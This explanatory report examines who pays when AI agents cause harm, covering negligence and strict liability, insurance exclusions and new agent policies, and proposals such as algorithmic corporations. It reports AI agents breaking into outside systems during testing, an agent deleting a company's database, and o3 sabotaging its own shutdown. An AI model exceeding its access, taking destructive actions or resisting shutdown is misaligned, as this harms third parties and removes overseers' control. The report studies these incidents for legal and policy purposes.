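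The rental company might try to avoid the caps by suing the vendor directly in negligence. Courts usually reject such claims because a single mistake can cost thousands of people money, and there is no obvious way to limit who can recover it. California's supreme court used this reasoning in 2019 when it ruled that a gas company did not have to compensate businesses for income they lost after a huge leak forced nearby residents to move away. Courts also reason that businesses can protect themselves by contract, but a small rental firm has little chance of renegotiating the terms of a company that supplies its supplier.

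The driver might do better with a claim like Moffatt's, which was based on relying on a careless statement. The driver would have relied on such a statement if the rental company's chatbot had confirmed on Saturday morning that the car was waiting, and the driver had then paid for a taxi to the counter. The deletion alone would not support this claim, because it was not a statement to anyone.

### Harm to strangers

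In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside systems during testing, including those of the software company Hugging Face. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed break-ins by its own models at three organizations. Third parties usually have no contract with the developer, so their claims aren't subject to a contractual cap on damages, but they also can't sue for breach of contract.

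Hacking law may be hard to apply to AI agents because it depends on intent. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped for agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon relied on against Perplexity, applies only if a person intentionally accesses a computer. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. If no employee wanted the agents to break in, a prosecutor may be unable to prove the intent needed to convict the company.

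Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejects the idea of an independent agent. At an event on September 25, he compared agents to tools and argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also objected to language that makes agents sound human, because he thinks companies use it to avoid liability. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) applies the same argument to PocketOS, saying that calling the agent "rogue" doesn't explain how it got the power to delete a database.

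Ferguson's comparison works well for a deployer whose agent misleads a customer, but less well for the July break-ins if nobody told the agents to break in. A better comparison for the break-ins might be a company that tests a dangerous machine near a public road. The company can be responsible for failing to build a fence even if it didn't intend a crash.

The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. It plans to seek testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Ferguson opposes new laws for now, and says that "audit trails tell the real story." Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need detailed logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. The logs would also help victims who could obtain them, but the FTC's job is to protect consumers, and its investigation will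 not by itself pay to repair another company's servers.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state sued on November 16 under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It wants the court to stop the practices, restore money that people and organizations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. This approach avoids the problem of intent because the complaint is about what people at OpenAI did. They allegedly tested models they knew to be dangerous in an environment they knew to be flawed, and misled the public about it.

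OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab." That may be a fair complaint about being the only defendant, but it is a risky defense because it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover tests like these because it exempts research, The Next Web reported in October. Any fine would go to the public budget, not to the victims.

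The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, deals with victims more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026. A company in Hugging Face's position would then presumably not have to prove that anyone at the developer wanted the break-in. Because the clause is aimed at developers, it would do little to help someone complaining about a deployer's careless setup. The draft has one Republican backer and is far from becoming law.

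### Whether existing law is enough

People who think existing law can handle agents point out that it has never required a defendant to intend or predict the exact accident. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. They cite a 1963 British case, *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, in which workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was badly burned in the explosion. The workers' employer was liable because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

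On this view, each published incident weakens the defense that the harm was unforeseeable. A company that gives an agent access to its live database today can hardly say that nobody expected a deletion. Baker McKenzie adds that employers' liability for their staff supports holding the people behind an agent responsible, as does the rule that a company can be bound by someone it allowed to appear authorized. A court could ask what access and authority a company gave its agent, much as it would for a new employee.

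The outcome then depends heavily on how broadly a court defines the kind of harm. Under a broad definition, such as "an agent exceeds its instructions," nearly everything an agent does wrong is foreseeable, and negligence comes close to strict liability. Under a narrower one, such as "an agent under test breaks into another company," a developer could more plausibly have called the harm unforeseeable before July 2026 than it can now. California says OpenAI had little excuse even before that date, because the company had been warning of AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years.

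Even when a risk is foreseeable, negligence law requires only reasonable precautions, so it can leave a victim without compensation. Suppose a developer plans a test with a 5% chance of a break-in that would cost strangers $100 million, and that isolating the test for $1 million would reduce the chance to 1%. The isolation prevents an average of $4 million in harm, so skipping it would be careless. A further safeguard would cost $2 million and reduce the chance to 0.5%. That prevents only $500,000 of harm on average, so a reasonable developer may leave it out. If the break-in happens despite the isolation, the strangers bear the $100 million loss.

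Under strict liability, the developer would pay. It would still leave out the $2 million safeguard, which costs more than it saves, but it would have to count the remaining 1% risk, an expected loss of $1 million, as a cost of the test. It might then decide not to run the test. This is a strong argument for strict liability when a developer exposes strangers to a risk they never agreed to. It is weaker when a business customer accepted a liability cap in return for a cheaper agent.

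Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability for deployers as an open question. They warn that if companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk, strict liability would discourage them from using agents. It also does little for victims if the deployer cannot pay.

Proving what happened is a separate difficulty. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes a person giving a task to an agent that divides it among thousands of others, so that by the end no human can easily reconstruct who decided what. In a statement also published by the research group LawAI, Arnold (2023) told US senators that existing law would work well in some respects but could leave victims uncompensated. He recommended joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of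 the companies responsible, leaving the companies to divide the cost among themselves. He also recommended treating AI as a product and limiting contracts that let powerful developers pass their liability on to others. Joint and several liability would help a victim in Weinstock's example, provided she could connect at least one responsible company to the harm.

Weinstock and two colleagues propose sorting AI systems by how medieval English law treated animals. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, a dangerous one with an owner is like a pit bull, and the owner is responsible in both cases. Low-risk systems without an owner are like foxes, which people mostly tolerated. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are like wolves, which medieval communities killed. Farrar gives the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, but the comparison doesn't quite fit.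 The agents were closer to escaped pit bulls, because even if they were out of control, everyone knows which company was running them, and California had no trouble deciding whom to sue.

Chesterman (2026) makes a similar distinction in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, writing that the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes but that this gets harder when delegation turns into loss of control. For most agents at work today, including the cabin's heating agent and the one at PocketOS, somebody chose the tools and granted the access, and a court can judge those choices. The remaining gaps for victims come from caps and the rule on pure economic loss, both of which legislators could change without resolving any questions about autonomy.

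Even strict liability needs a defendant, so it can't help someone harmed by an agent that nobody can trace. Some scholars would make the AI itself liable, and Blycha and colleagues want a register that ties every agent to a legally responsible person. The EU directive allows but doesn't require member states to compensate people through public or industry schemes when they can't recover from anyone liable under it. The directive's narrow list of damage applies to these schemes too, so a driver who lost only a booking would still get nothing.

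## Insurance for losses caused by AI agents

If a court orders a company to pay $50 million and the company owns only $1 million, its victims will get $1 million at most. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a judgment-proof company also has too little reason to prevent the harm, because it can't lose more than it owns.

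### Why a small company skips precautions

A hypothetical company worth $1 million uses an agent to set the temperature in cold stores full of other people's medicines. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent makes a mistake that ruins $50 million worth of medicines. Alarms and fixed temperature limits would cut the chance to 0.2% and cost $100,000 a year. The company is strictly liable, and no contract caps what it owes.

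The precautions cost $100,000 a year and reduce the average annual harm from $500,000 to $100,000, so society gains $300,000 a year. But the company can lose only its $1 million, so its own average loss falls from $10,000 to $2,000. The precautions would save it only $8,000, and it would have to own more than $12.5 million before they saved it more than they cost. Shavell points out that the problem is milder under negligence, because a careful company then owes nothing. Here that raises the saving to $10,000, which is still far less than the cost of the precautions.

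The company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily either. If it bought $50 million of cover, 98% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A law could require full cover, but its effect would depend on what the insurer can see. The table assumes that premiums equal average claims, with nothing added for the insurer's costs.

| Who pays | Yearly cost without precautions | Yearly cost with precautions | Cheaper choice |
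|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500,000 | $200,000 | Take them |
| Company with no insurance | $10,000 | $102,000 | Skip them |
| Company with full cover, priced on its precautions | $500,000 | $200,000 | Take them |
| Company with full cover at a fixed price | $500,000 | $600,000 | Skip them |

In the third row, the insurer checks for the alarms and charges $400,000 less if it finds them. In the last row, it can't check, so it assumes that nobody has them. This can be worse than no insurance. Without insurance, the company would have $1 million of its own at stake and would at least pay $5,000 for a safeguard that worked as well as the alarms, but with full cover at a fixed price it has no reason to.

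Full cover also shows a company whether the agent is worth running. The agent costs $200,000 a year with insurance and precautions, so a company that earns less than that from it would rightly switch it off.

### What insurers have excluded

Most policies that businesses hold today don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policy neither names the risk nor excludes it. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be silent, according to an industry study described in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the study, sells explicit cover for agents and so has an interest in the finding.

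Since January 2026, US insurers have had a standard way to end silent cover. The Insurance Services Office, owned by the data company Verisk, drafts the forms that most American general liability policies build on. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that the office issued optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) lists three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from a business's products and completed work.

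Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the exclusions' definition of generative AI, which includes any model that is trained on data and can create text or code. The model in almost any current agent fits this definition, since its requests to tools are text. A landlord whose heating agent let a pipe freeze could therefore lose cover for the neighbor's flooded rooms. The exclusions would have made little difference to PocketOS, because general liability policies don't usually pay for lost data or purely financial losses.

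Some insurers want to go further. W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Under that wording, a customer might lose cover because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. The paper also reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

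These numbers count permissions, which insurers may never use. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. In July, a Verisk vice president who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters, as claiming that most companies don't know they have lost cover. The claim may be true, but the filings alone don't show it.

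Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE will still pay if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, but many losses caused by agents don't involve one. Most cyber policies are written for security events such as break-ins, whereas the agent at PocketOS used a valid token and no outsider was involved. CSIS adds that coverage under some policies depends on the meaning of "user." If it means only employees and contractors, an agent's actions may not be covered.

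An exclusion may improve the behavior of a company with plenty of assets. Silent cover resembles the last row of the table because the insurer never asked how the agent was set up, and a rich company that loses this cover must again pay for losses with its own money. But if a company is worth only $1 million, the same exclusion leaves its victims with almost nothing.

### The first policies for agents

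AIUC plans to set its prices according to how safe an agent is, Fortune (2025) reported at the startup's launch. It judges this with its own standard, AIUC-1, which has 51 requirements on matters such as data leaks, unauthorized tool calls, activity logs and plans for failure. The voice AI company ElevenLabs has been through the process, and its employee Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, describes the steps:

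1. AIUC reviews what the agent can do and which safeguards it has.
2. The company fixes the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the live system with simulated incidents, including prompt injections and attempts to provoke unsafe tool calls.
4. An auditor accredited by AIUC weighs the evidence and decides whether to certify the agent.

This takes four to eight weeks. AIUC then repeats the technical tests every quarter and the full audit every year. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests. By contrast, the startup Klaimee offers cover in under 24 hours, after 30 questions about how the customer governs its agent and more than 100 test probes.

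The number of tests matters because serious failures may be rare. An agent that fails on average once in 100 attempts has a 37% chance of passing 100 probes. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 56% chance of passing all 5,835, but at 300 tool calls a day it would fail about once a month. Deliberate attacks should find faults faster than random sampling, but they are less suited to finding ordinary mistakes like the hardware shop's bolt order.

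AIUC insures customers for up to $50 million each. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something false, as Air Canada's chatbot did. Armilla AI, whose backers include insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million in cover. Its policy pays for claims over an agent's wrong decisions and improper tool use, damage to other people's property, and some regulatory fines. Munich Re's aiSure works more like a warranty. Munich Re and the customer agree on an error rate for a particular system, and Munich Re pays if the system exceeds it.

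Some of the new cover leaves out the most common kind of deployer. CSIS notes that AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so it doesn't cover a firm that uses ChatGPT. More generally, liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so it doesn't help a victim whose claim fails because of a contractual cap or the rule on pure economic loss. A car rental firm worried about another PocketOS deletion would do better to insure against its own loss of business.

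AIUC's several roles create a conflict of interest. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity expert, notes that it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. But Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC's pay may include commissions that are higher when the insurer's losses are lower. This gives AIUC some reason to be strict, though less than if it paid the claims itself.

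### Why the price is partly a guess

Insurers usually base premiums on past claims by similar customers, and few such claims exist for agents. CSIS cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but Insurance Journal's account shows that most AI litigation has concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. Those cases don't help much in pricing cover for an agent that pays invoices.

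It is also unclear which losses insurers should group together. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was about how the company had obtained books, but CSIS attributes both that settlement and the C$812 that Air Canada paid to the same failure, a system that confidently generates false content. An average of the two losses would be meaningless to an insurer.

The limited loss history for AI agents goes out of date quickly. A deployer may switch to a new model every few months, and the new model may make different mistakes, whereas a driver's record predicts next year's accidents because the driver stays much the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC study, warns that traditional methods will struggle to keep up. AIUC's quarterly tests partly address this, but a model can change the day after a test.

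The hardest problem is correlated failure, in which many users suffer losses at once because they depend on the same model or supplier. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million, and will see more than 130 only once in several hundred years. Premiums of $100 million and a modest reserve are enough to cover the claims.

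Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that hits them all. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Signing up more customers normally makes an insurer's results steadier, but here it only makes the bad year worse. Real portfolios fall between the two cases. Even if a tenth of each customer's risk comes from a shared fault, the insurer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 billion loss.

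Property insurers limit their losses from a single flood by capping how many houses they cover on one flood plain. An insurer of AI agents could similarly limit its cover for users of any one model. But CSIS says insurers often can't see which models their customers use, and the customers may not know either if a vendor chooses the model for them.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS quotes, expect worries about insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted." They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risk over about 20 years.

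### Compulsory insurance and a public backstop

Nearly every US state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, and a similar rule for deployers would directly address the problem of judgment-proof companies. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such a rule can also keep people out of worthwhile activities if they can't afford the premium up front. The best level of required coverage may therefore be less than the full possible harm. Requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets instead wouldn't make them less careful, as insurance can, but it would exclude small firms even more indiscriminately.

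A sensible rule would base the required cover on what an agent is allowed to do. If a hardware shop's agent could cause other people at most $50,000 in losses, and the chance of that happening in a given year was 1%, insuring it would cost about $500 a year before the insurer's expenses. An agent running a cold store would need far more cover.

No insurer sells developers enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. A law that required each developer to carry $10 billion today would in effect ban their work. Anyone who would welcome that should argue for a ban openly.

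Nuclear power posed the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover commercial plants at a price the utilities could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made the industry insurable with government support. Today, each operator carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators pay into a shared pool afterward. The act caps what the operators owe, and Congress would have to decide how to cover any loss above the cap. CSIS describes this arrangement less precisely, as the federal government backing both layers.

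The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies on this model. The AIUC study outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion, a $30 billion disaster would leave taxpayers or victims to bear $9.5 billion of the losses. A developer would share the cost of its disaster with its competitors, which weakens its incentive to prevent one but gives the competitors a reason to press for higher standards.

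The comparison with nuclear power fails because it is harder to define what counts as an AI accident. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas a faulty model might cause small losses at thousands of firms before anyone connects them. Any backstop would need to define precisely what triggers it. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether a war exclusion applied to its claim of about $1.4 billion, and they did not settle until January 2024.

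A government that promises to pay for disasters may encourage them. The AIUC study makes this criticism of the US terrorism insurance program, which it regards as a subsidy in practice. CSIS recommends preparing a government backstop but collecting loss data first, since nobody can set its size sensibly without that data. China is moving faster. Its March 2026 guidelines call for a national risk reserve to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies, mainly to speed up adoption.

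### Whether insurers reduce risk

An insurer can profit from dangerous customers by charging them more, so it may price risk without reducing it. The history of other industries offers evidence both that insurers reduce risk and that they don't.

Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of much American fire law. Car insurers paid to set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced car design. CSIS presents these as proof that insurers can act as regulators. The examples are encouraging, but CSIS doesn't estimate how many fires or deaths the insurers prevented, or what governments would have done without them.

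Cyber insurance is the main counterexample. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, discussed by CSIS, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for shallow security measures and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance the criminals.

Shavell's model may explain why the results differed. An insurer can easily check whether a building has sprinklers, but not whether a company's staff reuse passwords. Some precautions against losses from agents are easy to verify, such as a spending limit or a backup with an outside provider, but others are not, such as a clerk's attention to the payments she approves.

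There are two rival proposals for getting this information. CSIS wants governments to license independent organizations that verify AI systems, an idea developed by the nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS paper. Connecticut will begin a pilot in July 2027. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these verifiers. It proposes compulsory insurance instead, because an insurer that approves a dangerous system risks its own capital. That is an advantage over a paid auditor, but risking their own capital didn't help cyber insurers see what their customers were doing, so compulsory insurance would still need good inspections.

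Agents may be easier to inspect than people because they can leave a record of every action. The startup Harbor, which raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer with this access could charge less for an agent that can't delete backups, and raise the price as soon as someone gives the agent an access token with broader permissions. It could also test the human approvers with fake invoices and base part of the premium on the results.

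## Proposals to make the AI itself answerable

An injured person can't collect from a deployer or its insurer without knowing whose agent caused the harm. Finding out is hard when many agents work on the same task. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) show why with an invented case set in 2030.

A user lets an AI assistant, a Claude model, speed up their home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a GPT model, while a group of small Qwen models examines nearby routers and exchanges data with an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI visits because the home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's router. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, the mapping service's operator says it only passed on users' data, and nobody admits to running the Claude copy that approved the connection.

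It isn't obvious how many agents this case involves. The Claude copies started out identical but received different tasks, and models from rival developers worked on one plan. Even a single long-running agent can have its model, instructions and memory replaced one by one until nothing of the original remains.

### Thin and thick identity

The law professors Arbel and Salib and the philosopher Goldstein use "thin identity" to mean a link between an AI's action and a human who may have to answer for it. Without that link, a court can't begin to ask whether someone was careless. People who use agents also have a reason to hide their connection to them, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity. Singapore already asks deployers, in its framework, to keep records of such links.

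"Thick identity" identifies the AI agent itself as a unit with stable goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision. A goal here is only a pattern in behavior, such as trying one way after another to get the same result. To explain why the boundaries between agents matter, Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. Copies of a model could be indifferent to each other, like the first pair, or satisfied when any one of them succeeds, like the second.

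Some evidence suggests that whether other copies exist affects how models behave. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held the only copy of them, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more.

Arbel and colleagues want thick identity because they think holding humans liable won't always work. The responsible human may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. But their main argument is that people can't fully predict what an agent will do. A developer trains a model on examples and rewards, and the model generalizes from them in ways that nobody fully foresees. The deployer then adds instructions, and the agent makes hundreds of choices that neither of them considered. More care would not have prevented some of the resulting harm, and checking every step would defeat the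 purpose of having an agent. They point out that if a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage, the law doesn't punish only Walmart, because the employee knew the plan and could easily have stopped.

This is a good argument against relying on negligence alone, but a weaker one against strict liability, which gives an owner who can't make an agent safer a reason not to run it. The comparison with the employee also assumes that an agent would respond to the threat of a penalty. The FTC's chairman, who regards agents as tools, would reject the comparison itself.

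### A company run by AI

The proposed solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp," which identifiable humans would own and AI would manage. An ordinary Delaware corporation can't be managed this way because its directors must be human. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name.

When the owner sets up an A-corp, a managing agent receives a secret digital key that lets it spend the company's money and sign its contracts. The managing agent can also issue limited tokens to other agents, which might let one read the network settings and another spend up to $100. A public registry would record who owns each A-corp, the public keys for checking its signatures and, if the company wishes, the limits on each agent's authority. A supplier's software could check an order against the registry in less than a second.

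Any action that carries a valid credential counts as the A-corp's own. The law doesn't recognize the agents inside the A-corp separately, so the A-corp can't argue that one of them exceeded its authority, and a court never has to determine how many there are.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge without anyone having to read a model's goals. Every goal takes resources, above all computing power, and the A-corp owns the resources. A managing agent that gives the key to an agent with different goals may lose everything, with no legal remedy. If one Claude agent has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book one to Copenhagen, the first would do better to keep the key, give the second a narrow task such as comparing taxi prices, and widen its access later. A-corps that share their keys unwisely will run out of money and stop operating. Those that remain should behave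 as if they had one set of goals, and an order to pay damages would make those goals harder to achieve.

They doubt that enough people would adopt the system voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator, and a money launderer would prefer not to check anybody's credentials. So they would eventually require agents to present credentials for significant public actions and require businesses to verify them.

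### A canceled order for jam

A hypothetical A-corp sells gift boxes that its customers pay for in advance. Its purchasing agent orders 5,000 jars of jam with the company's label from a small jam maker for $30,000, payable on delivery. After the jam maker has filled the jars, the managing agent finds similar jam for $20,000 and cancels the order. A discount store will buy the labeled jars for $5,000, which leaves the jam maker with a loss of $25,000.

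With the registry, the signature on the order proves which company placed it, so the jam maker can sue the A-corp without finding out which copy of which model canceled. If the purchasing agent had been limited to $10,000, the registry check would have failed before the jam maker bought any fruit.

Collecting the money is harder. Say the A-corp started with $35,000 in cash and has spent $20,000 on the other jam. Even if the jam maker wins, it can recover at most $15,000. The table shows what the managing agent would calculate, assuming an even chance that the jam maker sues and wins, and ignoring legal costs.

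| Cash at the start | Left if it keeps the order | Left if it cancels and isn't sued | Left if it cancels and loses in court | Average if it cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $7,500 |
| $60,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 | $27,500 |

The richer company does better by keeping its promise, while the poorer one does better by breaking it. This is another instance of the judgment-proof problem, and here a more rational agent makes the problem worse.

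One concern is that owners would put as little money as possible into an A-corp and use it to avoid liability. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability, under which an owner can normally lose only what she invested, partly because it would encourage people to use the form. They reply that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, when the owner mixes its money with her own, or when she uses it for fraud. Limited liability also would not protect an owner who told the agent to cancel wrongfully. They want courts to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

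An owner can already run her agent through an ordinary limited liability company (LLC), so the A-corp would not create this loophole. But asking a court to hold the owner personally liable could easily cost the jam maker more than the $10,000 it is still owed. The registry and the spending limits did help the jam maker, but a legislature could require both without creating a new kind of company. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of capital would help it more than either.

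### Companies with no human members

The law professor Shawn Bayern, whose work Arbel and colleagues cite, has argued that existing company law may already allow a business with no humans in it:

1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member, which is the term for an LLC's owner.
2. The company's operating agreement provides that it will do whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The person withdraws, leaving a company that has no members but still exists.

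The third step is the doubtful one because a model law that many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. The operating agreement would have to override that rule, and a court might not allow it. If it worked, a victim could sue the company for whatever it had, but the company would have no owner. An A-corp, by contrast, must always have a human owner.

Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would be useful mostly for crime. He also worries that such businesses would move to whichever jurisdiction regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could deny unregistered agents access to American markets and to computing power.

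Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered, is considering something close to an A-corp. John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, set out the plan in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). In their Fortune commentary (2026), they argue that a legal form would create "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out a conflict of interest, since Patibanda-Sanchez would run the program and Nay founded the company building it. Nay also co-wrote a 2023 paper in *Science* arguing that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from running a company.

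An artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would have a single member, a person or another organization, and would operate only in a supervised trial. According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, the member would have to keep the company adequately funded, and would lose limited liability for failing to do so or for using the company to commit fraud. That rule might have helped the jam maker, depending on how much funding counts as adequate. But the main drafter told Spotlight Delaware that the bill is also meant to protect owners from liability for what the AI does.

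The bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is still a draft and would need a three-fifths vote in each house. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported in November that nobody had introduced it yet, and that it would exempt many of the records AICs give regulators from public disclosure. That exemption would make it harder for outsiders to learn from the trial's failures. On October 26, James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

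### Deposits

Other proposals would make an agent put up money before it acts. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes using smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold a payment and release it once they receive proof that the work is done. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes treating agents as identifiable businesses that forfeit a deposit for misconduct. Ruan works for a blockchain foundation whose system uses its own digital token, so he has an interest in the idea.

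In the jam maker's case, the A-corp could have put a $25,000 deposit in escrow when it ordered. The deposit would have counted toward the price on delivery or gone to the jam maker on cancellation. Canceling to save $10,000 would then have cost the A-corp $25,000 for certain, and the jam maker would not have needed a lawyer.

The drawback is that the money is tied up from the day of the order, and $25,000 is most of what the smaller A-corp has. Someone also has to decide who gets the deposit. A program can verify the result of a calculation, but it can't check a complaint from the A-corp that the jam has gone bad.

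Because new agents own nothing, Xu would also let them pledge their reputation, as a public score based on past work. The next supplier might see a ruined score and be warned, but the jam maker would get no money from it. Ruan warns that agents will learn to manipulate such scores unless some institution enforces them.

### States that deny AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have instead enacted laws against AI personhood, in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a fourth such law.

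Other states have bills but no law yet. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would." Missouri has a bill pending. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky lawmaker announced a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal charges.

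Most of these measures might not stop an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI managing it. Tennessee's law, for example, excludes AI from the definition of a "natural person," but a company isn't a natural person either. Ohio's House Bill 469 would forbid AI to lead a business, own property or bear liability, and would hold users liable instead (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). That would rule out A-corps entirely, but the bill was still in committee in April. Its sponsor wants to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defense (Ohio Capital Journal, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). The sponsor and Arbel's group both want someone to answer for the harm, but they disagree about whether a company run by AI makes that easier.

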